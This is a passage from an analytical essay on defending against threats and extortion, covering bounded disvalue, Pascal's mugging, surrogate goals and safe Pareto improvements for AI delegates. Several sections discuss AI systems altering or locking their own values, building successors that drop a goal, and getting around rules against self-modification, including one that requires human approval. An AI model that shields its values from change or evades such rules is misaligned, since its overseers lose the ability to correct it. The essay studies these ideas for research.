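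A civilization might instead count each harm as at most *k* times what it costs a rival to produce. With *k* = 1.6, ruin by a button that costs $500 to press counts as $800, as before. If the button cost $5, the same ruin would count as $8. The largest demand the target would accept now shrinks along with the threatener's costs, so the break-even point is at least

*c* / (*c* + *kc*) = 1 / (1 + *k*),

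or 38%, however cheap the harm is. Against a rival that knows about it, this discount is better protection from cheap disvalue than any fixed floor.

But most suffering that is cheap to cause has nothing to do with threats. Factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's discussion of how moral progress can reverse. Farmers crowd animals into sheds to save money, not to extort anything from people who care about animals. Under the discount, every further saving would make the animals' suffering count for less. Or suppose a careless company runs a million programs, each of which costs $1 and suffers in a way that the original values rate as bad as losing $10,000. The civilization should be willing to spend up to $10 billion to stop this, but with the discount it would spend at most $1.6 million.

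The weights would also change with technology. If the cost of running a program falls from $500 to $5, its suffering counts for a hundredth as much, though nothing has changed for the program. Baumann notes, in discussing decoy goals, that how practical a threat is depends on circumstances that change over time and differ between threateners. The civilization must also decide whose costs to use. If it uses those of its most efficient rival, one rival's invention lowers the weight of a harm wherever it occurs. Fines and prison sentences also add to a threatener's costs, so a society that punished cruelty severely would give it more weight than one that left it unpunished.

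The civilization could avoid these results by applying the discount only when somebody makes a threat. Baumann calls this kind of change "dormant". It requires a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

A dormant discount probably doesn't change the civilization's values at all. The civilization still minds factory farming and careless software as much as ever, and it regrets the full harm if a threatener carries out a threat. It has only adopted a rule of refusing any demand worth more than *k* times the resources needed to carry out the threat. Baumann makes a related point about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose a whole policy in advance instead of judging each situation as it arises. Such an agent could act as though it had different values whenever that was the best policy, without modifying anything.

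### Which moral views are most exposed

A civilization might also adopt a limit on disvalue through moral reflection unrelated to threats. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how good the future would be on each view if executed threats used up a small but meaningful share of resources.

A view is *bounded above* if it puts a limit on how good things can get, and *bounded below* if it puts a limit on how bad they can get. Bounded views also differ in how they combine good and bad. *Separate aggregation* adds up all the good things and applies the limit, does the same for the bad things, and then combines the two results. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit to the result.

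The effect of a threat can depend heavily on whether good and bad are aggregated jointly or separately. For example, let *v*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which always lies between −1 and 1. A civilization has 10 units of good things, worth *v*(10) = 0.91, and a threatener can add one unit of bad. Joint aggregation gives *v*(9) = 0.90, a loss of about 0.01. Separate aggregation gives *v*(10) + *v*(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, so the same threat matters about 55 times as much. The first unit of harm can still count for a great deal even though the lower limit makes the millionth count for very little. If the threatener could add 20 units of bad, the threat would matter more under joint aggregation, which would give −0.91, than under separate aggregation, which would give about −0.04.

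Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future, on a scale where extinction has zero value.

| Moral view | The future, if executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bad things not much weightier than good | Probably mostly great |
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bad things much weightier | Probably not mostly great |
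| Bounded above, separate aggregation, lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper | At most zero overall |
| Bounded above, separate aggregation, no lower limit or a far more distant one | Probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded above, bad things not much weightier | Uncertain |
| Unbounded above, bad things much weightier | Probably not mostly great |

The third row comes out at zero because a large enough future gets close to both the upper and lower limits. Under separate aggregation, total value then approaches the sum of the two limits, which is zero if they are equal in size, as a footnote in Forethought's essays explains. On this kind of view, surprisingly little can spoil a future. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of a civilization spread over 10²² stars, with one part in 10²² of it bad. If a pleasant society around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit,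 then one star's worth of bad things gets halfway to the lower one, and the future is not mostly great.

The third and fourth rows show that a lower limit improves the verdict from negative to zero without preventing any suffering. But the table takes the amount of executed threats as given, so it doesn't count the possibility that threateners will threaten a civilization less often if they know it minds a harm less.

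A civilization that wanted safety above all would be drawn to the view in the top row. That view has a strange implication, which *No Easy Eutopia* calls "scale tipping". If a future contains a million galaxies of bad things and enough galaxies of good things to balance them exactly, adding one happy solar system can make it count as mostly great under joint aggregation. If the view has no lower limit, or a very low one, its supporters may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a nearly ideal one.

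The limit would also have to apply to the difference humanity makes, not to the universe's total value. The universe is so large that humanity could move that total only a tiny distance along the curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. On that stretch, adding twice as much suffering is almost exactly twice as bad, so the limit would give no protection.

### Pascal's mugging

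The best argument for some limit on disvalue involves threateners with almost no credibility. A target gives in when *qH* is greater than *D*, so if *H* has no limit, a threatener can make up for a tiny chance *q* of following through by describing a bigger harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in a blog post.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger threatens to shoot the philosopher Blaise Pascal but has forgotten to bring a gun, so he promises to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal at first replies, reasonably, that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and Pascal concedes a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger both has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger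 offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days. The expected gain is 100 days, against the one he would give up, so Pascal, whose utility has no upper limit, hands over the wallet.

If no harm can count for more than *K*, a threat must have a credibility of at least *D*/*K* to work, however terrible the harm it describes. This may be the most useful effect of Armstrong's floor. Even a very low floor, which would rarely affect ordinary decisions, is enough to defeat a mugger who relies only on inventing worse harms.

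A floor on disvalue does not help with Bostrom's offer, which calls for a ceiling on value. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* similarly distinguishes threats from offers. Someone committed to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only mutually beneficial trades has nothing to fear from the threat, so the threat does not require any limit on value. But the commitment gives Pascal no reason to turn down a generous trade.

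### The debate over bounded value

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) argues that every way of dealing with tiny chances of enormous value has a serious drawback. In its story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than one time in 10²¹, and dies that night.

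A theory that endorses the whole series is *reckless*. A theory that rejects one of the swaps is *timid*, since it rules out taking a tiny extra risk for any gain, however large. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For anyone who maximizes expected value, being timid means having an upper limit on value.

The same argument works for suffering, where being timid means setting a floor on how bad an outcome can be. If the tickets carry years of torment instead of happy years, each seems worse than the one before. Someone with a floor has to say that, at some point, ten times as much torment with a 0.1% lower chance is no worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than an upper limit, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad, and because a floor leads to extreme risk-seeking when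 things are going very badly.

They also object that limits make decisions depend on distant events. If value has a floor, the badness of a new harm depends on how much has already gone wrong, including long ago in remote galaxies. A civilization that learned of enormous suffering in the distant past might conclude that it was already near the floor and stop caring about suffering at home.

In a related example, historians in a utopia cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly horrific. If value has a ceiling and the past was as good as it seems, helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An act that helps only a few people, and only if the past was horrific, may then count as better. Near a floor on value, the corresponding mistake would be to act as though things were secretly fine, because only then would an action make much difference.

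Unbounded values are no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest assumptions, anyone who is reckless must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that such a person would in practice constantly chase tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. A threatener could exploit the negative version, since any mention of infinite suffering would outweigh every finite concern.

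Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless option, which it calls "fanaticism", because the alternatives seem worse. Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism would, among other problems, make moral rankings depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) replies to both versions of this argument. The general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism, so they cannot simply count in its favour. This weakens the objection about distant galaxies, but it does not make gambling near a floor more sensible.

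*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) presents a more damaging result for anyone who wants to use limits on utility as protection. Such limits rule out giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of something astronomically better. But most real choices slightly change the odds of outcomes that are already fairly likely, and in those choices a bounded utility function can be just as fanatical as an unbounded one.

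A civilization that limits value with *v* could give in to a demand it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it uses joint aggregation, and its future is equally likely to contain 999 units of net good or 499 units of net bad. A threatener can raise the chance of the bad future from 50% to 50.1%. Complying with its demand would reduce the good future to 499 units and deepen the bad one to 999. Without limits on value, the civilization would refuse, because complying lowers the expected total from about 249 to −250. But *v* is almost flat at both ends, so complying lowers the value of either future by only 0.001, while avoiding the extra risk is worth about 0.002. With limits, the civilization therefore complies.

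Tarsney recommends a middle position on which a person may have no preference between some certain goods and some long shots. A target like this would have no settled response to some threats, so a threatener could not count on it to give in.

A civilization that is still working out its values has another difficulty, because it will not be sure that a floor is correct. *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example with three moral views. On each, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which has no lower limit. A civilization that gave the third view only a 1% chance of being right, and averaged across the views, would still rate the worst future at about −101. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that there are many ways to put moral views on a common scale, and that the choice can change the answer dramatically.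 But Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, and gives reckless theories any credence, must be reckless too. On that approach, a threatener only has to persuade the civilization that its floor might be wrong.

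## Surrogate goals: giving threats a harmless target

A floor on disvalue gives a threatener no reason to aim for the very worst outcomes. Another way to steer it away from those outcomes is to give it a different target. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered this for AI systems and concluded that the simple version would fail. Tobias Baumann, who developed the idea in more detail, is more hopeful.

### An exact record of the worst outcome

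In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as the danger of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that designers should keep an AI's design as different as possible from any design that would bring about such an outcome.

An AI that contained an exact statement of human values, *U*, would violate this principle. A system that maximizes *U* differs by a single minus sign from one that minimizes it, and in a badly built system a cosmic ray might flip that sign. If the AI is not immune to extortion, an extortionist could also use *U*, because the most effective threat would be to bring about the outcome with the lowest *U*. Most unaligned AIs would have no reason to seek that outcome, since they would kill people only as a side effect of pursuing something else. Yudkowsky therefore thinks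 that hyperexistential catastrophes are a narrow range of outcomes, and that designers can keep AIs far away from them.

He then considers a patch in which the designers add a term *W* that makes the worst possible thing a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write the code.

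Yudkowsky objects that the AI would not want to keep *W*. It would notice that nobody would write the code if *W* didn't single it out, so the easiest way to prevent that would be to build a successor that doesn't mind the code being written. In his terms, the patched values are not *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent with them would choose to change them.

He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI built for limited tasks could label death and everything worse than death "bad", and never learn which fates people dread most. This amounts to Armstrong's floor set at extinction, and it has the same drawback, because the AI would have no reason to turn a fate worse than death into death. A civilization still working out its values could also use this approach only temporarily, since that work is supposed to produce a full statement of them.

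### The platinum sphere

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work at the center in 2016. The center is a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. Baumann published the first post about the idea in 2017 and coined the term *surrogate goal* for an added goal that doesn't matter under the original values and is meant to draw threats away from what does. Yudkowsky arrived at his patch independently.

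In Baumann's example, the target adds a term *V* to its original values *U*. *V* makes the target care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If *V* has enough weight in *U* + *V*, someone who would have threatened to kill the target will threaten to make the sphere instead.

Suppose that in the standard example the sphere costs the threatener $500 to make, the same as pressing the button, and that the target now minds the sphere as much as losing all $10,000. The threatener's calculation doesn't change, so at *p* = 1/2 it still expects to gain $250. But by the target's original values, carrying out the threat now does no harm, so the target's expected loss falls from *pD* + (1 − *p*)*H*, or $5,500, to *pD*, or $500.

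| Chance that the target yields (*p*) | Threatener's expected gain | Target's expected loss, no surrogate goal | Target's expected loss, surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $0 | $7,000 | $333 |
| 0.5 | $250 | $5,500 | $500 |
| 0.9 | $850 | $1,900 | $900 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

As the last row shows, the target still loses whatever it hands over, so a target that always gives in is no better off with the sphere than without it. A surrogate goal addresses Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about resources spent on carrying out threats, but not their worry that people with good values may lose most of what they have to extortion. Baumann acknowledges this and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

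One large advantage of the sphere over a floor is that it does no damage when a threatener does not know about it, whereas a floor backfires. The surrogate goal still fails, because the threatener threatens the target's money instead. But the target minds losing money as much as ever, so it responds as it would have without the surrogate goal.

Paul Christiano said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2019 that surrogate goals first struck him as crazy, but that he had since become much more enthusiastic about them. He found a related bounty scheme more plausible. In that scheme, a would-be threatener proves that it could have made a threat with a real chance of causing extreme disvalue, and the target pays it slightly more than the threat would have gained it. In the sphere example, the bounty would be about $251, half of what the target expects to lose with the sphere, because nobody wastes $500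 on making one.

But a target who pays to be left in peace has to know what the threat would have been worth, which means estimating how the threatener would otherwise have behaved. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, say one attraction of surrogate goals is that the target can leave that estimate to the threatener. Christiano himself said it was "incredibly complicated" to work out whether the bounty would work.

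### Choosing the decoy

Baumann sets out several requirements, and the sphere turns out to be a poor fit for some of them.

The new goal should not interfere with the old ones. An agent that dreads a common object would spend much of its time getting rid of it, so Baumann picks an object that almost never occurs and suggests making it even rarer by specifying its temperature or an irregular shape. Even a rare object may cause some interference. If the target thinks there is a 1% chance that a prankster will make the sphere, it should be willing to spend up to $100 to prevent that, and this money is wasted by its original values.

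A dormant surrogate goal would avoid this waste, because the target would mind only spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat. Like a dormant discount, such a goal depends on detecting threats, and Baumann thinks training AI systems to do so reliably may be a critical problem in its own right.

Dormancy also makes a bolder version conceivable, in which the target comes to hate something that its original values would welcome. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants paperclips and expects to meet enemies. It visibly makes itself hate green paperclips, and its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which is what it originally wanted. Unless the hatred is dormant, the AI will also stop making green paperclips itself. Baumann considers this version especially brittle, but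 notes that if it worked, carrying out threats would make the world better.

The surrogate goal should also be independent of the original ones. If the target of a death threat adopts "prevent murder" as its surrogate, a single death threat endangers both goals. Even with independent goals, a threatener might raise the stakes by threatening the target's life and the sphere together, and caring more about the sphere than about survival does not rule this out. Baumann suggests making the disvalue grow without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by proposing a larger sphere instead. But this would expose the target to Pascal's mugging, since a threatener with almost no credibility could compensate by threatening to build a sphere the size of a galaxy.

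Threateners also have to believe that the target holds the surrogate goal. If the target only pretends to dread the sphere and the threatener sees through the pretence, it will threaten the target's life after all. A target that really dreads spheres has good reason to keep quiet about them, so Baumann recommends announcing the change before making it. He also suggests that AI systems could have surrogate goals from the start, or that a threatener might be able to check the target's values by running a faithful simulation of it.

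This requirement conflicts with the first one. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people mostly learn what others value by watching what they do. An agent that repeatedly goes out of its way to avoid death clearly cares about survival, but a surrogate goal that never interferes with anything gives observers no such evidence, and a dormant goal would be the least visible of all. To make the goal visible, the target could waste some resources on preventing spheres, or its designers could make all its goals open to inspection.

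### Staying neutral toward the threatener

Finally, Baumann requires that the change make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish the target for it, as they might with a floor. If it makes them more attractive, it encourages extortion, which destroys value on average. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying any defence that threateners would resent, so that any punishment falls on the sphere. A recent research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk takes seriously the stronger claim that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

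The platinum sphere does worst on neutrality. At that size it would weigh roughly 880 kilograms and contain tens of millions of dollars' worth of metal. A threatener that can ruin the target for $500 would not bother to make one, even if it could sell the platinum afterwards. Baumann is more concerned that the cost could change. Advances in mining could make spheres cheap, or industry could use up the platinum. He therefore suggests a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal, or a rule that assigns a different surrogate to each set of circumstances.

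Oesterheld and colleagues note that if the target minds both threats equally and they cost the same, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The target could create a preference by yielding slightly less often to threats against its original goal, but this would make things worse when a threatener ignores the surrogate out of incompetence. Alternatively, the target could choose a surrogate that is slightly cheaper to threaten. For example, if making the sphere costs $490, threatening it is worth $255 to the threatener at *p* = 1/2, compared with $250 for threatening the money.

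The discount has to be larger if the threatener has doubts. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the target doesn't really mind spheres and will ignore the threat. The chance of success drops from 50% to 45%, and the threatener will choose the sphere only if

0.45 × $1,000 − 0.55 × *c* > $250,

which means the sphere must cost less than about $364. The agenda proposes discounts of this kind as compensation for the risk a threatener takes by going along with the scheme.

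### Several targets at once

The calculation changes again when other people also mind the original harm. In Baumann's example, the target has relatives who don't want her to die. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, while a threat to kill her still puts pressure on the whole family, so a threatener may go back to death threats. Similarly, in a civilization where many groups mind suffering and each has its own surrogate goal, a threat to run programs that suffer would put pressure on all of those groups at once.

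Sharing one surrogate goal is a problem when agents' original goals only partly overlap. A group that cared little about the original harm could end up making concessions to prevent spheres because of threats meant for others. Baumann proposes mapping original goals to surrogate goals in a way that preserves the distances between them, so that two agents' surrogate goals are as similar as their original goals.

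It is hard to see how everyone would agree on the mapping, since the choice of surrogate goal is arbitrary. Agents also might not want to follow it, because they might prefer a rare surrogate goal that attracts fewer threats, or a popular one whose other holders are powerful enough to forbid threats against it.

### What the threatener knows and the target does not

In practice the target has to choose its surrogate goal without knowing exactly how a threatener will compare it with the original. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a case in which only the threatener knows its costs. Call the cost of carrying out a threat against the original goal *c*ₒ and the cost for the surrogate *c*ₛ. These include effects on the threatener's reputation, so either could be negative for a threatener that gains respect by following through. The threatener picks the surrogate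 whenever *c*ₛ is lower. If it carries out every threat that the target refuses, the target's expected benefit is

(1 − *p*) × *H* × Prob(*c*ₛ < *c*ₒ).

Against this, a threatener with a cheaper threat can drive a harder bargain. Baumann measures the effect with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule by which two parties settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Let *α*, between 0 and 1, stand for how credible the threat is. Failing to agree then leaves the target with −*αH* and the threatener with −*αc*. A payment of *D* makes the target better off by *αH* − *D* and the threatener better off by *D* + *αc*, and the product of the two is largest when

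*D* = *α*(*H* − *c*)/2.

Each dollar taken off the threatener's cost can therefore raise the target's payment by as much as 50 cents. The expected bargaining loss is *α*/2 times the average of *c*ₒ − *c*ₛ, where the difference counts as zero whenever *c*ₛ is larger.

Baumann works through a case in which both costs follow bell curves. Suppose each has a standard deviation of $100, the threat is fully credible (*α* = 1), *p* is 1/2, and *H* is $10,000.

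| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is, on average | Share of threats it attracts | Expected benefit | Expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $2,500 | $28 |
| $100 | 76% | $3,801 | $60 |
| $200 | 92% | $4,607 | $103 |
| $300 | 98% | $4,915 | $150 |

If the target knew the costs, a discount of one cent would attract every threat. Because it doesn't, it has to give up some bargaining power to deflect nearly all of them. That loss is worth accepting here because the harm is so large. Raising the discount from $200 to $300 saves about $300 and costs about $50. If the harm were only $600, the same increase would save about $18 and still cost about $50, so the target would do better to let some threats through.

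The threatener may also be unsure how much the target minds each harm. Nearly everybody fears death, but an outsider can only guess how much an agent dreads platinum spheres. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) represents the target's vulnerability on each goal by a number *x*, and shows that even if the surrogate is more vulnerable on average, a risk-averse threatener may still target the original goal.

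One of his examples is a threatener whose payoff is 1 − 1/*x*. It does very badly if it picks an almost invulnerable goal, and gains little more from a highly vulnerable one. Suppose it knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, while the logarithm of its estimate for the surrogate follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Averaging 1/*x* shows that the surrogate's average vulnerability must be at least *e*^(*σ*²) times the original's for the threatener to prefer it. When *σ* is 1, so that the threatener is about two-thirds sure of being within a factor of 2.7 of the right answer, the surrogate must be 2.7 times as vulnerable. When *σ* is 2, it must be 55 times as vulnerable, which would be a severe loss of bargaining power. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners have payoffs like this, but the example suggests that a target may gain more from making its surrogate goal easy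 to understand than from making it more tempting.

### Whether the target would keep the goal

Yudkowsky's objection to his own patch also applies to Baumann's sphere. Agents usually have reason to preserve their goals, because a future self with different goals would act differently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects almost any sufficiently powerful AI to protect its goals for this reason, but allows an exception when an agent can gain by adding a new preference and showing it to an opponent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove formally that an agent will essentially not change itself if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges them by its current goals.

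The proof assumes that the rest of the world does not react to the change, which is false if a threatener can read the target's values. The theorem is therefore no reason against adopting *V*, but it also does not guarantee that the target will keep *V*.

The standard example shows what would tempt the target to change its values again. Judged by *U* + *V*, a sphere is as bad as ruin, so at *p* = 1/2 the target's expected loss is back to $5,500. If it deletes *V* and threateners go back to threatening its money, it still expects to lose $5,500, so it gains nothing. In Yudkowsky's version, *W* is the worst thing possible, so the AI's new values rank almost any other threat as an improvement, which gives it a strong reason to delete *W*. This suggests that a decoy should attract threats by being easy to threaten, and should carry no more weight than the harm it replaces.

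The target would be more tempted to add a second surrogate goal than to delete the first. Judged by *U* + *V*, a second goal would cut the expected loss to $500, for the same reason that the first did under *U*. The target could then want a third. By the original values, one decoy is as good as another, and adding more does no harm in itself. But a threatener that expects the target to keep adding decoys has little reason to treat the current one as a real goal.

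Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that is easy to prevent but would otherwise happen at least once, so the agent can't make it go away just by ceasing to mind it. This gives the agent a reason to keep the goal, though it doesn't obviously stop the agent from adding another. In the comments under his post, Baumann asked why the agent couldn't have a rule against changing its dislike of spheres. A commenter answered that it would find ways around the rule, such as altering how it reasons about extortion, or even ending its own existence if it dreaded spheres enough. Omohundro similarly expects that AIs that feel revulsion at modifying themselves would build other agents to do the work for them.

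Baumann proposes that the agent should care about keeping its new values for their own sake. Miller and colleagues give another reason for protecting values against later changes. In one of their stories, an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and each adopts both goals in equal measure. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their shared values the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The AI that originally wanted paperclips now hates them, although each change to its values looked good to it at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that when it first changed its values, it should have included a strong aversion to any later change that its original values would oppose.

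Baumann concedes that a lock is risky for an agent that may have good reasons to change its values later. A civilization still working out what it values would have to fix *V* in place while leaving *U* open. Locking values too early could also prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

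Baumann's main answer to Yudkowsky is that an agent following updateless decision theory would not need *V*. Since it settles its policy in advance, it can keep its original values and treat a threat to make the sphere as it would treat a threat to destroy its money. When the threat comes, paying $1,000 to prevent a harmless sphere looks foolish by *U*. But if the agent were disposed to refuse, a threatener that could predict this would threaten the money instead, and the expected loss would be $5,500 rather than $500. The agent has no added goal to delete or replace, but it must still convince threateners that it will follow the policy. That may be harder for an agent that openly regards spheres as harmless.

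### Flags, holy books and the next generation

Baumann designed surrogate goals mainly for AI systems, because people cannot easily make themselves dread something arbitrary, such as a platinum sphere. In a footnote, he says a whole society might be able to adopt a surrogate goal, if everyone agreed, by instilling a somewhat arbitrary goal in its next generation. He adds that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might count as surrogate goals for the success of a country or religion, though he calls this debatable and presumes that nobody adopted them for that purpose.

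A national flag partly resembles a surrogate goal, since burning one leaves the country's territory and army intact, yet people may mind it intensely. But a flag costs only a few dollars, so threatening to burn one takes far fewer resources than threatening the country itself. Rivals that want concessions also tend to threaten tariffs or invasion instead, presumably because governments yield more readily to those threats. And burning a flag can still do serious harm, because the outrage can lead to riots in which people die.

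A more basic problem is that people would have feelings about the decoy. An AI might act to prevent spheres without feeling anything about them, but children raised to dread spheres would suffer when somebody made one. Their parents' values presumably count that suffering as bad, so the more the children cared about spheres, the more real harm carrying out the threat would do.

Such a goal also probably wouldn't survive reflection. People who thought carefully about what they valued would probably ask why spheres mattered, and learn that earlier generations had chosen spheres because they didn't matter. Baumann considers an indirect version, in which an agent says it cares about whichever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work out the details. He points out that nobody can threaten a goal that hasn't been determined yet, so threateners might go back to threatening the original goal.

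A civilization with unsettled values also can't be sure that its surrogate goal is harmless. If it chose some obscure computation as the goal and later concluded that the computation could suffer, it would have led its rivals to threaten it with something that mattered.

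## Changing the instructions of delegates and leaving the values alone

A target that adopts a surrogate goal has to fear something it has no reason to fear, and it may later change its mind. But parties to a dispute often bargain through lawyers, agents or software, and a principal (the party a delegate acts for) can give its delegate a goal that the principal doesn't share. A company that is indifferent to platinum spheres could pay its lawyer a bonus that shrinks whenever somebody makes one. The lawyer would then bargain to stop people from making spheres, while the company's own values stayed the same.

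Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a theory of such instructions in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. They call it *safe* if the principals can be certain of this without predicting how their delegates would otherwise have bargained.

### The Demand Game

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. A country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without raising an army. Each cell lists Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

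| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better than not having one, whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise armies and only the four top-left cells matter. Each country would like to demand the desert while the other refrains. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war.

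The parliaments could avoid the war by agreeing to split the desert, but each needs some idea of what it would get without a deal to know whether a split is an improvement. If each expects its own commission to win the desert, no split will satisfy both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution doesn't require the parliaments to settle this. Both tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat the outcome in which both countries demand the desert as though it were war. Each parliament might, for example, pay its commission according to this table:

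| Aliceland's commission ↓ / Bobbesia's commission → | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the numbers from the top left of the first table, so the commissions should make the same demands as before. If both would have sent armies, both now send only their leaders. The commissions lose as much pay as they would have lost in a war, but each country gets 1 instead of −3, according to the first table. In the other three cases, each country gets what it would have got anyway.

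To estimate the gain roughly, suppose each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.75 under the original instructions and 1 under the new ones. The parliaments don't need this estimate to see that the new instructions can't hurt them.

### What the guarantee depends on

Write Γ for the original game and Γˢ for the altered one, in which the delegates have fewer options and possibly different payoffs. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the delegates reach when they play Γ, and let *u* be the principals' own payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

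*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ))

for every principal, with certainty. The same *u* appears on both sides, so the principals judge the result entirely by their original values.

The certainty comes from two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the opponent does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play *isomorphic* games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the options and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other.

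To show that both assumptions can hold at once, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate owns a book with a page for each kind of game, with isomorphic games sharing a page. The delegate crosses out the inferior options, finds the right page and does what it recommends. Such delegates would compete for the desert with leaders exactly as they would have with armies.

Human delegates may not be so consistent. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, so names and settings can matter even when the payoffs are the same. Two leaders alone in a desert might find it easier or harder to compromise than two generals would. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. This keeps the theorem true, but fewer pairs of real situations will then count as isomorphic.

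The first assumption can fail too, if the delegates can make binding commitments of their own or hire further delegates. An advanced AI acting for a civilization might well be able to do both.

The instructions must also be conditional. If Aliceland left its army at home regardless, Bobbesia could send one and take the desert. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to play the altered game only if the other parliament has given the same instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that instructions of this form can sustain any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing only its own instructions. The proof requires that each side get at least as much from the original game as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

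### When only one side changes its instructions

A threatener may not want to sign an agreement, so improvements that one principal can make alone are more useful to a target. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two robots share a resource and each choose which of two projects to work on. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary. But this also changes what the robot gains from each project, and the other owner might worry about ending up with the worse project. The first owner therefore adjusts the robot's payoffs so that it faces the same choice between projects as before.

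A surrogate goal for a delegate works similarly. In the standard example, the target could tell its delegate to consider the threatener burning $500 of its own money as bad as the target losing its $10,000. The threatener can then make either threat.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a party that can commit by itself still has reason to care whether its commitment leaves the other side worse off, because the other side may retaliate. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often split the money equally. A party might also want a reputation for resisting commitments that harm it, but it has no reason to resist one that leaves it no worse off.

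### Falling back after a clash

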